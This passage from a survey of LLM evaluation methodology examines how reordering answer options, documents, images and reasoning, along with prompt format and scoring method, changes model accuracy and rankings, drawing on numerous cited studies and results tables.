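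Rewording can also change the meaning of the original, a risk that reordering mostly avoids. When GPT-4o reworded the theorem that a number which divides two others also divides their sum, it wrote that a number divides the sum "exactly when" it divides each of them. This is false, because 3 divides 4 + 2 but divides neither 4 nor 2. Thomas and Thomas found errors of this kind in 7 of 15 rewordings they checked.

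Faulty rewordings can change a ranking. A check of MathCheck, a benchmark with 129 groups of reworded problems, found four of them. Removing these dropped GPT-4o from second to fourth among four models, because it had given the expected answer to three of the faulty items while other models had not. Before the removal, each model was about one group ahead of the next.

### Five kinds of reordering

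Paruchuri, Koyejo and Adeli (2026), in *Same Evidence, Different Answer*, tested order on a much larger scale. They ran 18 models that accept both text and images on 12 datasets, for a total of more than 400,000 trials, and reordered five kinds of input:

- **Options:** the answers to a multiple-choice question.
- **Passages:** three to six short texts, in questions that often require combining several of them.
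- **Documents:** two to six whole documents, which normally appear in the order in which a search system ranked them.
- **Images:** two to six images that belong to the same question.
- **Mixed material:** text, images and tables together, mostly in questions that call for an answer of a paragraph or so.

All the models saw each item in the same six orders. If an item had fewer than six possible orders, some were repeated. For mixed material, where two answers can differ in wording but agree in substance, Gemini Pro judged whether an item had flipped. The researchers excluded image questions that refer to an image by its position.

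The table shows the percentage of items that flipped, with the lowest in each column in bold.

| Model | Options | Passages | Documents | Images | Mixed | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 11 | **13** | **8** | **10** | 25 | **13** |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 13 | 24 | 11 | 13 | 26 | 17 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 17 | 20 | 13 | 14 | 26 | 18 |
| ChatGPT 5.5 | **9** | 23 | 26 | 15 | **24** | 19 |
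| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 20 | 28 | 33 | 21 | 30 | 26 |
| ChatGPT 5.4-mini | 23 | 40 | 27 | 31 | 36 | 31 |
| Qwen3.5-VL 27B | 27 | 34 | 29 | 26 | 38 | 31 |
| Qwen3.5-VL 9B | 40 | 41 | 28 | 20 | 52 | 36 |
| MedGemma 27B | 43 | 46 | 25 | 19 | 51 | 37 |
| InternVL3.5 14B | 40 | 42 | 19 | 26 | 61 | 38 |
| InternVL3.5 38B | 29 | 42 | 37 | 25 | 60 | 39 |
| Kimi-VL-A3B | 45 | 46 | 28 | 18 | 59 | 39 |
| Qwen3.5-VL 4B | 46 | 47 | 23 | 33 | 53 | 40 |
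| InternVL3.5 8B | 44 | 46 | 19 | 33 | 57 | 40 |
| InternVL3.5 4B | 45 | 50 | 28 | 23 | 65 | 42 |
| MedGemma 4B | 57 | 58 | 34 | 19 | 77 | 49 |
| Qwen3.5-VL 2B | 67 | 57 | 41 | 58 | 71 | 59 |
| Qwen3.5-VL 0.8B | 79 | 72 | 41 | 35 | 84 | 62 |
| All models | 36 | 41 | 26 | 24 | 50 | 35 |

Every model changed some of its answers when the order changed, for every kind of input. On average, mixed material produced the most flips and images the fewest, but these averages come from different questions and scoring methods. A question with two images also has only two possible orders, so its answer has fewer chances to flip than the answer to a question with ten options.

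Paruchuri and colleagues found that reordering the solved examples before school math problems flipped at most 0.5% of the two Gemini models' answers. Reordering the tool descriptions in a prompt flipped none of 200 items when the request clearly called for one particular tool, but it flipped more than half of the items in a harder set of requests. This resembles the pattern for answer options, where flips were concentrated on items the model was uncertain about.

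### Which model is the most stable?

Which model wins depends on what the evaluator reorders. When the options were reordered, ChatGPT 5.5 changed its answer 9% of the time and Claude Opus 4.7 did so 13% of the time. When the documents were reordered, the rates were 26% for ChatGPT and 11% for Claude. ChatGPT was more stable in three of the five kinds of reordering, but Claude had the lower average rate because of its large lead on documents. The winner therefore also depends on whether the evaluator counts wins or averages the rates.

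Of the 15 pairs among the six commercial models at the top of the table, four change order between options and documents. Three of the four include ChatGPT 5.5, because it falls from first place to fourth.

The gap on documents comes from about 370 items, so it is too large to be an accident of which questions the researchers sampled, but part of it may come from scoring. For passages and documents, Paruchuri and colleagues compared short answers as strings of text after standard cleaning, so a model that answers "New York" in one order and "New York City" in another would presumably count as having flipped. If ChatGPT 5.5 varies its phrasing more than Claude Opus does, it would look less stable on documents even if its answers always meant the same thing. Chance also plays a role, because both models ran with some randomness, and the researchers' main control, which repeated identical prompts,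 covered only the Gemini models.

Changing the prompt may also affect which model is more stable. Paruchuri and colleagues asked the two Gemini models to restate the evidence in a standard form before answering. On medical questions with supporting passages, this lowered Gemini Pro's flip rate from 30% to 18% but raised Gemini Flash's from 26% to 30%, making Pro the more stable model instead of Flash. The test used at most 100 questions, so the initial four-point difference is weak evidence. On math questions with images, the instruction changed neither model's flip rate.

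Across all 18 models, the correlation between ability and flip rate was about −0.95, so the more able models nearly always flipped less often. However, Paruchuri and colleagues estimated ability from the same trials they used to count flips. A model that answers an item correctly in all six orders cannot flip on it, so high accuracy automatically keeps the flip rate low. The models also come from a few families with similar training, so they amount to fewer than 18 independent cases. The researchers therefore treat the correlation as a description of these models, not as a general law.

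Even so, the two rankings differ. Among the six commercial models, Claude Opus flipped slightly less than Gemini Flash despite its lower estimated ability, and Claude Sonnet flipped less than ChatGPT 5.4-mini.

The study doesn't report each model's accuracy in each order, so we can't tell from it whether the most accurate model changes with the order. The most relevant check ranked the six commercial models using only the items whose answers were the same in all six orders, and the ranking didn't change. This suggests that the ranking didn't depend on the unstable items, but it isn't a direct comparison of rankings between two orders.

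The study also gives a rough idea of how much order can change accuracy. The Gemini models averaged 62.9% with a single order, 58.0% with the least favorable orders and 67.4% with the most favorable ones. The last two figures are limits, like the results for the best and worst option orders, and a benchmark that gives every model the same random orders is unlikely to approach them.

### Moving the image

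Some models accept an image along with a written question, and the image can go before, after or within the text. Wei, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Do Multimodal LLMs Understand Order?*, tested 14 such models on three benchmarks and found them sensitive to the order of the answer options and to the order of text and image.

Zhang (2026), in *Where the Image Sits*, tested how the position of an image affects the answers of seven small open models. The image appeared before the instructions, between the instructions and the question, between the question and the options, or after the options. The models did not generate text. Instead, Zhang took the option label with the highest probability as the answer, much as the original MMLU code does. Average accuracy on six datasets was 70.8%, 70.9%, 67.4% and 52.2%, respectively. Moving the image from first to last changed 41% of the answers.

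Zhang reran the first and last placements on three complete datasets. A-OKVQA has 1,145 questions about everyday photos, EuroSAT has 2,700 satellite images to classify by land use, and Pets has 2,600 photos of cats and dogs to identify by breed. Accuracies are in percent, and the highest in each column is in bold.

| Model | A-OKVQA, first | A-OKVQA, last | EuroSAT, first | EuroSAT, last | Pets, first | Pets, last |
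|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 87.2 | **82.4** | 55.2 | **55.1** | 87.5 | **83.8** |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 85.9 | 78.8 | **57.5** | 52.4 | 89.8 | 66.5 |
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 82.3 | 67.1 | 53.1 | 52.9 | 75.8 | 40.2 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 88.0 | 79.7 | 37.4 | 29.1 | **91.9** | 58.8 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | **91.4** | 56.8 | 49.4 | 45.7 | 69.9 | 7.2 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B | 81.7 | 33.8 | 49.1 | 11.7 | 45.4 | 3.8 |
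| Idefics3-8B | 82.0 | 24.5 | 34.7 | 11.4 | 61.2 | 3.9 |

A different model wins each of the three datasets when the image comes first, but Qwen3-VL-8B wins all three when the image comes last. On Pets, moving the image from first to last lowered Qwen2.5-VL-7B's score by 33.1 points and Qwen3-VL-8B's by only 3.7, so Qwen2.5-VL-7B went from 4.4 points ahead of Qwen3-VL-8B to 25 points behind. LLaVA-OneVision-7B dropped from first to fifth on A-OKVQA. Of the 21 pairs of models, six switched order on A-OKVQA and three on each of the other two datasets.

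The standard prompt format of the two LLaVA models always puts the image first, so Zhang had to move it by editing the input directly. Those models may have done badly with the image moved because they were never trained on such inputs. But the winner changed on all three datasets even when only the four Qwen models were compared, and their format allows the image to go anywhere. The margins were wide on Pets and narrower on the other two. On A-OKVQA, Qwen2.5-VL-7B led Qwen3-VL-8B by only 0.8 points with the image first and trailed it by 2.7 with the image last.

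It is not clear why models do so badly when the image comes last. The image is then only about five tokens from where the model answers, compared with almost 50 when it comes first, so distance can't be the cause. Zhang suggests that models may do better with the image first because they trained on prompts in that order. The option letters don't explain the effect either, since about as many answers changed when Zhang reassigned the letters and kept the options in place.

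These results may not carry over to larger models or to models that write out an answer. Zhang notes that earlier work with such written-answer models also found the image more useful at the start than at the end, but found the middle worst. In Zhang's own tests, an evaluator could avoid most of the problem by putting the image anywhere before the question, since the first two positions gave almost the same accuracy and only 4% of answers differed between them.

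### Swapping two images

In *OneScene-Bench*, Suhas, Das and colleagues (2026) found much smaller effects when they swapped the images and kept the text in place. Their benchmark has 1,300 questions, each with two photos of the same scene from different viewpoints. A model may have to count the chairs in a room without counting any twice, decide whether the photos contradict each other, or judge which of two objects is closer to a third. The researchers ran four open models on all the questions with the photos in both orders.

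The benchmark gives each model five scores, three of them for counting. Changing the order of the images changed the score by four points or less in 18 of 20 comparisons. In the other two, Gemma-4-31B's score changed by 6.0 points on one of the counting tasks, and LLaVA-OneVision-2-8B's changed by 9.0 points on judging distances. Suhas and colleagues conclude that image order is not a major source of variation in their benchmark.

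Small changes in score can still reverse the ranking of two models whose scores are close. On questions where both photos show the same objects, InternVL3.5-38B led Qwen3-VL-32B by 72.0% to 70.0% in the original order. Swapping the photos changed InternVL's score by 3.5 points and Qwen's by 0.5, but the paper reports only the size of each change, not its direction. If InternVL's score fell, it lost first place among the four models, and if it rose, its lead grew. On questions where one photo shows only some of the objects in the other, the gaps between the four models' scores were too large for the swap to change their ranking.

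## Does reasoning before or after the answer change which model wins?

Whether models reason before or after answering can change which one wins. In one experiment with images, a model led its rival by 17 points when it explained first and trailed by almost 24 when it answered first, though only on one type of question. Many of the other reversals involve gaps small enough to be due to chance. Current reasoning models work through a problem before they show any text, so an instruction to answer first probably affects them less than the amount of reasoning the evaluator allows.

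The experiments change one of three things:

- whether the model reasons at all before it answers
- whether it writes its reasoning before or after the answer
- the order in which it works through several problems

A model told to answer first has written no reasoning when it picks its answer, just like a model told to reply with only a letter. The difference between answer-first and reasoning-first prompts is therefore largely whether the model answers without or with reasoning. The advantage of using an answer-first prompt instead of a letter-only one is that it also asks for an explanation, so the requested output is about the same as with a reasoning-first prompt.

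### Why an early answer commits the model

Let *q* be the question, *a* the answer and *r* the reasoning. A model that answers first draws *a* from P(*a* | *q*) and then *r* from P(*r* | *q*, *a*). A model that reasons first draws *r* from P(*r* | *q*) and then *a* from P(*a* | *q*, *r*).

A model's answer can depend on whether it reasons before or after answering, because in practice its probabilities for the two orders aren't consistent. If they were, P(*a* | *q*) × P(*r* | *q*, *a*) and P(*r* | *q*) × P(*a* | *q*, *r*) would both equal the probability of answer *a* and reasoning *r* together, given question *q*, and the order wouldn't matter. A model may be unable to work out a long sum in the single step before it writes a number, yet manage it easily after writing out the intermediate results. If it has to write the number first, it guesses. It can't go back and change the number, and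 it tends to justify it in the explanation.

*Order Matters in Hallucination* (Xie, 2024) gives an example in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet was asked whether Nigeria has won a Nobel Prize. When it answered first, the model picked "no", then mentioned that the Nigerian writer Wole Soyinka won the literature prize in 1986, and explained this away by distinguishing the country from its citizens. When it reasoned first, it mentioned Soyinka before answering and chose "yes".

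Reasoning first can also make an answer worse. Asked when to watch out for vampires, the same model correctly said that vampires aren't real when it answered without reasoning first. When it reasoned first, it noted that vampires are fictional, but then discussed vampire stories and concluded that one should watch out for them at night.

In *Where Do Embodied Decisions Come From?*, Lin, Zhou and colleagues (2026) show how strongly earlier text can steer the decisions of models that drive cars or control robots, whose "answer" is an action. When they replaced a model's reasoning with an incorrect version and left the camera image unchanged, its score for navigation decisions fell from 72.1 to 11.8.

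### The first test of both orders

Xie turned this into a test called *Reasoning Order as Benchmark*. The procedure is short:

1. Add an instruction to the question to give the answer first and then the logic, and record the option the model chooses.
2. Ask the question again with an instruction to give the logic first, and record the option.
3. Count the question as consistent if the two options match.
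4. Divide the number of consistent questions by the total.

The idea came from a well-known mistake, many models' claim that 9.11 is greater than 9.9. Xie noticed that the wrong replies began with the answer.

Xie ran the test on GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.1-70b, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Flash. The questions came from four multiple-choice datasets: 1,531 from MMLU, 817 from TruthfulQA (common misconceptions), 1,000 from LogiQA (logic puzzles) and 447 from a BigBench task in which the model picks the funniest misspelling of a film or band name. The share of questions that a model answered the same way in both orders ranged from 66% for Gemini on LogiQA to 90% for Claude on BigBench. Gemini's accuracy on LogiQA differed by only 1.8 points between the two orders, although about a third of its answers changed.

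Neither order was always better. Reasoning first raised Llama's MMLU score from 76.4% to 82.1% and Gemini's from 71.4% to 76.9%. On TruthfulQA, three of the four models did slightly better when they answered first. Xie attributes this to questions where common sense works better than step-by-step reasoning.

The ranking reversed on BigBench. GPT-4o-mini led Llama 85.0% to 82.3% when the models answered first, but trailed 81.7% to 85.9% when they reasoned first. Neither lead reaches the two standard errors or so conventionally needed to treat a gap as real. With 447 questions, the standard error of each gap is about 2.5 points if the models' mistakes are independent. The first gap, 2.7 points or 12 questions, is 1.1 standard errors, and the second, 4.2 points or 19 questions, is 1.7. Comparing the two models' answers question by question might give a somewhat more sensitive test, but that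 requires the individual answers.

There is slightly better evidence that the order affected the two models differently. The gap between them changed by 6.9 points, about two standard errors. But four models and four datasets allow 24 such comparisons, and at least one would probably show a change that large by chance. The ranking also reversed on LogiQA, again by small margins. GPT-4o-mini led Gemini 62.7% to 60.4% when the answer came first and trailed 61.2% to 62.2% when the reasoning came first. Claude ranked first on LogiQA and TruthfulQA in both orders.

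The appendix figures in Xie's paper swap the labels on the two prompts, printing the reasoning-first instruction under "answer-first" and vice versa, so the prompts in the body of the paper are the better ones to use when repeating the experiment. The swap is probably only a printing error, because the model outputs beside the prompts match their own labels. If the scores had been swapped too, GPT-4o-mini and Llama would still change places between the two prompts, but each would lead where the paper reports it behind.

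### A larger reversal, on one type of question

*Evaluating Explanation-Driven Vision-Language Reasoning via Generation Order Interventions* (Liang, Rippe and colleagues, 2026) reports much wider gaps. It compares two models that accept images, Qwen2.5-VL-7B and the older LLaVA-1.5-7B. Each item in the largest test pairs a photo with a sentence, and the model has to decide whether the photo supports the sentence (entailment), contradicts it, or does neither (neutral). The prompts differed only in whether they asked for the answer or a short explanation first.

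The table gives F1 scores, here on a scale from 0 to 100. The higher score of each pair is in bold.

| Label (items) | Reasoning first: Qwen-VL | Reasoning first: LLaVA | Answer first: Qwen-VL | Answer first: LLaVA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment (5,217) | **81.3** | 63.3 | **81.7** | 67.2 |
| Neutral (3,799) | **55.1** | 14.2 | **54.1** | 11.4 |
| Contradiction (5,720) | **79.2** | 62.4 | 52.1 | **75.6** |
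| Mean of the three | **71.9** | 46.6 | **62.6** | 51.4 |

On contradictions, Qwen-VL led by 16.8 points when it reasoned first and trailed by 23.5 when it answered first. With 5,720 items, gaps this large can't be an accident of which questions the test contained. But Qwen-VL kept a lead of more than 14 points on the other two labels in both orders, and a leaderboard that published only the overall score would show only that its lead shrank from 25 points to 11.

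An F1 score for a single label also depends on how readily a model chooses that label. A program that always answered "contradiction" would score 55.9 on this test, more than Qwen-VL scored when it answered first. Qwen-VL presumably chose the label too rarely in that order, perhaps because it answered "neutral" when it had not yet compared the sentence with the photo. LLaVA, by contrast, scored so low on neutral items that it can seldom have identified them correctly, and a model that mostly chooses between the other two labels will catch more contradictions. Some of the reversal may therefore reflect which label each model defaults to, more than how well it understands photos. The published scores don't include how often each model gave each answer, which would settle this.

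Unreadable outputs are another possible cause. Liang and colleagues asked for answers in a fixed format and found that the scoring program could not read as many of the outputs when reasoning came first. Qwen-VL often added extra formatting to its reply or did not choose an option. This can't explain why Qwen-VL scored 27 points lower when it answered first, because the formatting problems occurred mostly when reasoning came first. They could explain part of LLaVA's lower score when it reasoned first. But even if LLaVA had still scored 75.6 when reasoning first, Qwen-VL's 79.2 would have been higher, so the ranking would still have reversed.

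The reversal disappeared after Liang and colleagues fine-tuned both models on 100,000 further examples, each with an explanation, in both orders. Qwen-VL then led on contradictions by 87.4 to 83.5 when reasoning first and by 88.4 to 86.4 when answering first. Each model also gave the same answer in both orders on over 92% of those items, up from about 60%. This suggests that the original models could detect most of the contradictions but did not apply the labels consistently. Fine-tuning doesn't help an evaluator rank the models as released, because training on the test's own task changes them.

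The study's other results are weaker. On 70 hard questions that need outside knowledge, Qwen-VL led LLaVA by 80.0% to 65.7% when both reasoned first, but the two tied at 75.7% when they answered first, so the ranking didn't reverse. On Winoground, a test of matching photos to captions, LLaVA picked the first of two photos almost every time in either order, so its answers were stable but often wrong.

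### When answering first works better

In *HALDETECT at ImageEval 2026 Shared Tasks*, Hoque and Hossain (2026) obtained a clear improvement by making models answer before reasoning. The models had to look at a photo from the Arab world and pick the one true statement out of three. The two false statements were culturally plausible, and Hoque and Hossain suspected that writing about them before answering might lead a model to choose one.

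The table shows the number of errors on 500 items. The InternVL2 figures are correct only if the researchers also tested those models on 500 items, as their other counts indicate.

| Model | Reasoning first | Answer first |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 46 | 25 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 71 | 41 |
| InternVL2-8B | 49 | 42 |
| InternVL2-2B | 149 | 116 |

The 3B Qwen model made fewer errors when it answered first than the 7B model made when it reasoned first. Hoque and Hossain conclude that answer order can matter more than model size. The difference is only five items, and the confidence intervals overlap. It is not a rank reversal, because the two models ran under different instructions, and the 7B model was better when both used the same order. The comparison is still relevant to published scores, since two companies that each choose their own prompt can produce the same mismatch.

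The table appears to show a strict reversal between Qwen2.5-VL-3B and InternVL2-8B. InternVL2-8B made 22 fewer errors than Qwen2.5-VL-3B when both reasoned first, and one more when both answered first. A difference of one error can't establish which model is better, but the narrowing of the gap from 22 errors to one is more informative.

Two checks support the claim that answering first improved the decisions themselves. Changing the order altered 39 of the 7B Qwen model's answers, with 29 going from wrong to right and only eight from right to wrong. If the new order had only added noise, the changes would have been more evenly split. Hoque and Hossain also looked for replies that ran out of space before reaching an answer. InternVL2-8B had 16 of these when it reasoned first and none when it answered first. Excluding them lowered its reasoning-first error rate only from 9.8% to 9.3%, still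 above the 8.4% it had when answering first.

Lin and colleagues' driving and robot models also did better when they acted first and explained afterwards. Reasoning before acting helped weaker models, but made little difference to stronger ones or harmed them. Such an effect narrows the gap between weak and strong models and could reverse the ranking of two models with close scores. However, the researchers also trained the act-first models differently, which could also explain the difference in performance.

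### Models that don't write from left to right

If writing from left to right causes the early commitment, an instruction to answer first should do less harm to a model that can fill in its text in any order. *Thinking Out of Order* (Yu, Fu and colleagues, 2026) tested this with diffusion language models. Such a model starts with a row of blanks and predicts all of them at once. It keeps the words it is most confident about, blanks out the rest and predicts again. It can therefore settle the reasoning before the answer, even when the answer comes first in the text.

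Yu and colleagues wrote 1,000 problems in which a model has to find three or four numbers hidden in a long passage and put them into a formula. They compared LLaDA-8B, a diffusion model, with Qwen2.5-7B, which writes from left to right. They also tested LLaDA while forcing it to generate text strictly from left to right.

| Model | Reasoning first | Answer first |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | **91.8** | 29.4 |
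| LLaDA-8B, most confident words first | 69.0 | **57.3** |
| LLaDA-8B, left to right | 64.0 | 47.2 |

Qwen led by 22.8 points when the models reasoned first and trailed by 27.9 when they answered first. This is the largest reversal in any of these studies, measured by plain accuracy on a full set of problems. However, the problems are artificial and unusually well suited to showing this effect, because nobody can guess the result of a formula from common sense.

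The timing of LLaDA's answers fits the explanation. On problems that needed only addition, it had settled on an answer by about the tenth of 256 steps. On the hardest formulas it took about 203 steps, so it settled on the answer late even though the answer came first in the text. Even with this delay, LLaDA solved only one of the 109 hardest problems.

When it had to answer first, the left-to-right version of LLaDA lost 16.8 points, compared with 11.7 for the normal version and 62.4 for Qwen. Free ordering thus accounts for only about five points of the 51-point difference between Qwen's loss and LLaDA's, so other differences between the models must account for most of it. Training may be one of them, since Dream-7B, a diffusion model derived from a left-to-right one, was generally more sensitive to order than LLaDA. Another possible explanation is that Qwen gained far more from written reasoning,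 so it had more to lose.

### Reasoning compared with no reasoning

Many benchmarks require only a single letter from the model, either immediately or after reasoning. Hanna and Feng (2026) tested both formats in *A, B, C, or Stable?*, using 1,140 MMLU questions and ARC-Challenge, a set of 1,172 school science questions. Two of their four models swapped ranks on MMLU when the format changed.

| Accuracy (%) | Claude Haiku 4.5 | GPT-4.1 mini |
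|---|---|---|
| MMLU, letter only | **84.5** | 81.8 |
| MMLU, reasoning | 86.8 | **89.1** |
| MMLU, letter only, scorable replies | **87.1** | 81.9 |
| MMLU, reasoning, scorable replies | 87.2 | **89.4** |
| ARC, letter only | 94.5 | **95.8** |
| ARC, reasoning | 94.3 | **96.2** |

Claude led by 30 questions without reasoning, but GPT led by 27 with it, because reasoning added 7.3 points to GPT's score and only 2.3 to Claude's. Most of Claude's gain came from the change in format. When Hanna and Feng asked for only a letter, their program could not score 35 of Claude's replies and counted them as wrong. Among the replies it could score, reasoning barely changed Claude's accuracy. The ranking still reverses when the unscorable replies are excluded, so they did not cause the reversal.

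The reversal could still be partly chance. Each of the two main gaps is about 1.7 standard errors, close to the level of Xie's larger gap. The gap moved 5 points in total, or about 2.4 standard errors, which is fairly good evidence that reasoning helped GPT more than Claude. The evidence that GPT is the better model when both reason is weaker. When Hanna and Feng asked each question with the options in four different orders and took the majority answer, Claude led even with reasoning, by 90.3% to 88.9%. On ARC, GPT led under both instructions, and the two other models in the study, both smaller, stayed third and fourth throughout.

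*Filtered Reasoning Score* (Pathak, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested nine open models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters on six benchmarks. It ranked the models by accuracy under four conditions: a direct question, a question preceded by solved examples, and two versions of step-by-step reasoning, one that always chose the most probable token and one that sampled tokens randomly. It compared the rankings by Spearman correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones.

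The average correlation was only 0.49. About 11 of the 36 pairs of models (29.9%) changed order between two conditions, close to the 29% in Parupudi's experiment with option orders and prompt formats. A typical model's best and worst ranks on a benchmark were 3.5 places apart.

| Benchmark | Average correlation | Pairs that changed order |
|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra) | 0.77 | 19.0% |
| MATH500 (competition math) | 0.63 | 25.0% |
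| CommonsenseQA | 0.63 | 24.1% |
| GSM8K (school math) | 0.37 | 33.3% |
| SVAMP (simple word problems) | 0.26 | 38.4% |
| GPQA (graduate science) | 0.24 | 39.4% |

These averages don't isolate the effect of reasoning, because one condition adds solved examples and two of the four differ only in how the program samples. Some of the nine models also had special training to reason at length and may do so even when the prompt asks a direct question, so the direct condition may test different things for different models. Still, an evaluator who ranked these models on SVAMP with one prompt could say little about their ranking with another.

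### The order of several problems

A model that receives several problems at once can choose which to solve first. In *Thinking Hard, Not Smart*, Fan, Cheng and colleagues (2026) gave seven reasoning models exams of 5, 10 or 20 math problems. Each exam had a single limit on the total length of the reasoning and showed how many points each problem was worth. A sensible strategy is to start with problems that earn many points for little work.

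Most of the models started at the top of the page. The average correlation between the order of the problems and the order in which the models worked on them was 0.68. Point values had almost no influence on which problems the models did first. The models also spent less effort on later problems, and in 20-problem exams the five smaller models did substantial work on only 40% of the problems.

The order of the problems can affect the score. When easy problems were worth more points, putting the hard ones first lowered the scores of the two strongest models, DeepSeek-V4 Flash and Pro, by 16 to 19 points on average. They worked through the hard, low-value problems and ran out of room. The other five models mostly scored about the same in both orders. A loss that large in only some of the models could reverse the ranking, depending on how far ahead the DeepSeek-V4 models were to begin with.

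Two of the smaller models, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B and Qwen3-32B, did change places. The table shows the percentage of points each earned, in that order, averaged over the three exam lengths.

| Points | Easy first | Random order | Hard first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same for every problem | 27.8 – **28.4** | **27.7** – 27.6 | 27.5 – **28.8** |
| More for easy problems | **39.6** – 38.7 | 38.1 – **41.9** | 37.0 – **40.7** |
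| More for hard problems | 23.8 – **24.5** | **27.5** – 22.3 | **25.4** – 22.9 |

The lead changes in every row, and across the nine cells the reversal share is 4/9, or 0.44. The changes follow no clear pattern, since moving from easy-first to hard-first favors Qwen3-32B when easy problems earn more and the DeepSeek model when hard problems do. Five of the nine gaps are below 2 points. The two models are probably about equally good at this task, and a small change is enough to reverse their order.

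### Models that think before they answer

Most of the models in the answer-first experiments began writing their visible reply at once, but current reasoning models usually produce a long stretch of reasoning first, which the user may see only in summary or not at all. An instruction to give the answer in the first line applies to the reply. By then the model has already worked on the problem, so in the notation used earlier, it draws *a* from P(*a* | *q*, *r*) whether it is told to answer first or to explain first. The instruction only changes whether the explanation appears above or below the answer.

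Answer-first and reasoning-first scores should therefore be much closer for models with hidden reasoning than for Qwen2.5-7B or GPT-4o-mini. This is an inference from how the models work, and none of the answer-first experiments described here tests it. If the evaluator turns the hidden reasoning off, the answer-first instruction again makes the model commit to an answer before reasoning. If the reasoning hits a length limit, the model may have to answer from unfinished work or may never answer, as happened with InternVL2-8B. Hidden reasoning also has its own order, and in most of the models of this kind that Fan and colleagues studied, it followed the order of the page.

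Users once controlled a model's reasoning through the prompt, but now they largely do so through a setting. Many companies let users choose how much a model reasons, often with levels such as low, medium and high. More reasoning usually costs more and takes longer, but it can make answers much more accurate.

An effort level is therefore part of the configuration, like the option order or the scoring rule. If a leaderboard lists one score per model, its maintainers have to choose an effort level for each, and that choice could decide the ranking. In Hanna and Feng's experiment, a short request to reason helped GPT-4.1 mini three times as much as Claude Haiku 4.5, and a higher effort level could likewise favor one model over another. Listing each setting as its own entry avoids the choice. Lin and Lin (2026), in *Balance of Benchmarks*, counted 605 separately listed model settings in data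 on 14 benchmarks from the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis.

With separate entries, readers must decide which ones to compare. Two entries marked "high" may not be a fair match, because each company defines its own levels and one model may write several times as much as the other. Matching entries by cost or by the amount of text generated is more useful in practice, and it can produce a different winner.

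## How much does order matter beside prompt wording and scoring?

The order of the answer options usually matters less than how the answers are scored. In the most direct comparison, it also mattered less than the prompt format, although some of the format's effect probably comes from how the program read the replies. Most of this evidence comes from open models with up to 70 billion parameters that answered without reasoning first.

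### One grid for all three

Parupudi tests 12 open models from the Gemma, Qwen, Llama and Mistral families in 26 configurations that vary option order, prompt format and scoring. All configurations use the same 3,679 four-option questions from four benchmarks. In 24 of them, the model wrote a reply and a program looked for a letter or digit in it. The other two used *likelihood scoring*, in which the model wrote nothing and the program picked the option whose text was most probable as a continuation of the question, averaged over its tokens.

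The scores varied enormously. The model gemma4-31b scored 31% in one configuration and 89% in another, where random guessing would score 25%. Even the steadiest models varied by more than 18 points. Four models came first at least once:

| Format | Winner (configurations won) | Winner's score (%) | Lead in items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Letters with periods | gemma4-31b (6) | 87.3–88.6 | 158–206 |
| Letters in parentheses | gemma4-31b (6) | 81.5–82.5 | 187–240 |
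| Letters, "read carefully" instruction | gemma4-31b (4), qwen3-14b (2) | 74.2–75.4 | 7–27 |
| Digits | qwen3-14b (6) | 60.1–62.8 | 91–292 |
| Likelihood scoring | llama3.3-70b (1), mixtral-8x7b (1) | 60.5–61.0 | 1 and 3 |

Reordering the options changed the winner only under the "read carefully" instruction, where the two leaders were less than a point apart. Across the six orders, gemma4-31b's score varied by at most 1.3 points within any one of the three letter formats. But with the options in their original order, it scored 88.0% in one format, 82.3% in another and 75.1% in the third.

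Likelihood scoring put a different pair of models, Mixtral-8x7b and Llama, at the top of the ranking. Mixtral was 11th of 12 in the reference configuration, which used letters with periods and the original order, but came first or second under likelihood scoring. Its score hardly changed, from 63% to about 61%. It rose because the other models' scores fell, and gemma4-31b dropped to ninth and tenth place. The leads of one and three items are too small to establish whether Mixtral or Llama is better.

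Kendall's tau with the reference ranking averaged 0.42 across the whole grid, but it varied widely. At the lowest value, −0.09, slightly more than half the pairs of models were in the opposite order.

### Letters, digits and the words around them

Changing the option labels from letters to digits put qwen3-14b first under all six option orders. In the original order, gemma4-31b led qwen3-14b by 8 points with letter labels and trailed it by at least 2.5 points with digit labels.

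The two formats differ in their instructions as well as their labels, although Parupudi treats the labels as the only difference. The letter prompt ends with "Answer with the letter only:" and the digit prompt with "Answer (1-4):", which doesn't rule out other text. The program cut off each reply after eight tokens and counted it as wrong if it contained no valid label. A model that began with a few words of introduction could therefore lose the point even if its full reply would have been correct. The result was the same in all six orders, but the instructions differed in all six too, so the repetition doesn't show that the labels were responsible.

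Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) report an even more extreme case in *Flaw or Artifact?*, where changing letters to numbers completely reversed the ranking of four open models on ARC-Challenge. Across 12 differently worded prompts, the average rank correlation between prompts for these models was only 0.30 under likelihood scoring. It rose to 0.92 when the models wrote their answers and Gemini 2.0 Flash judged whether each one matched the correct answer.

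With this judge, each open model's accuracy had a standard deviation of about one point or less across the 12 prompts. That is similar to the effect of option order on gemma4-31b, so wording may matter little more than order once the scoring method can identify the answers. But the judge didn't make every ranking stable. On GPQA, a harder science test, the correlation for the same four models rose from 0.15 to only 0.50.

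### How many correct answers survive

Parupudi compared the three choices by changing one at a time and counting the items that a model got right under every variant. The table gives the averages as percentages of all items. The split by family is calculated from each model's published results.

| | Reference score | Right in all option orders | Right in all formats | Right under all scoring methods |
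|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 12 models | 75 | 60 | 40 | 31 |
| Four Gemma models | 80 | 68 | 37 | 18 |
| Other eight models | 73 | 56 | 41 | 38 |

Option order hurt performance the least for 11 of the 12 models. This small effect is more convincing because option order had six variants, compared with four formats and three scoring methods, which gave models more chances to do badly.

Parupudi concludes that scoring matters most. That conclusion depends heavily on the Gemma models, since format and scoring did almost equal damage to the other eight models. The measure is also strict, because one bad variant removes an item. It counts lost answers, not changes in rank.

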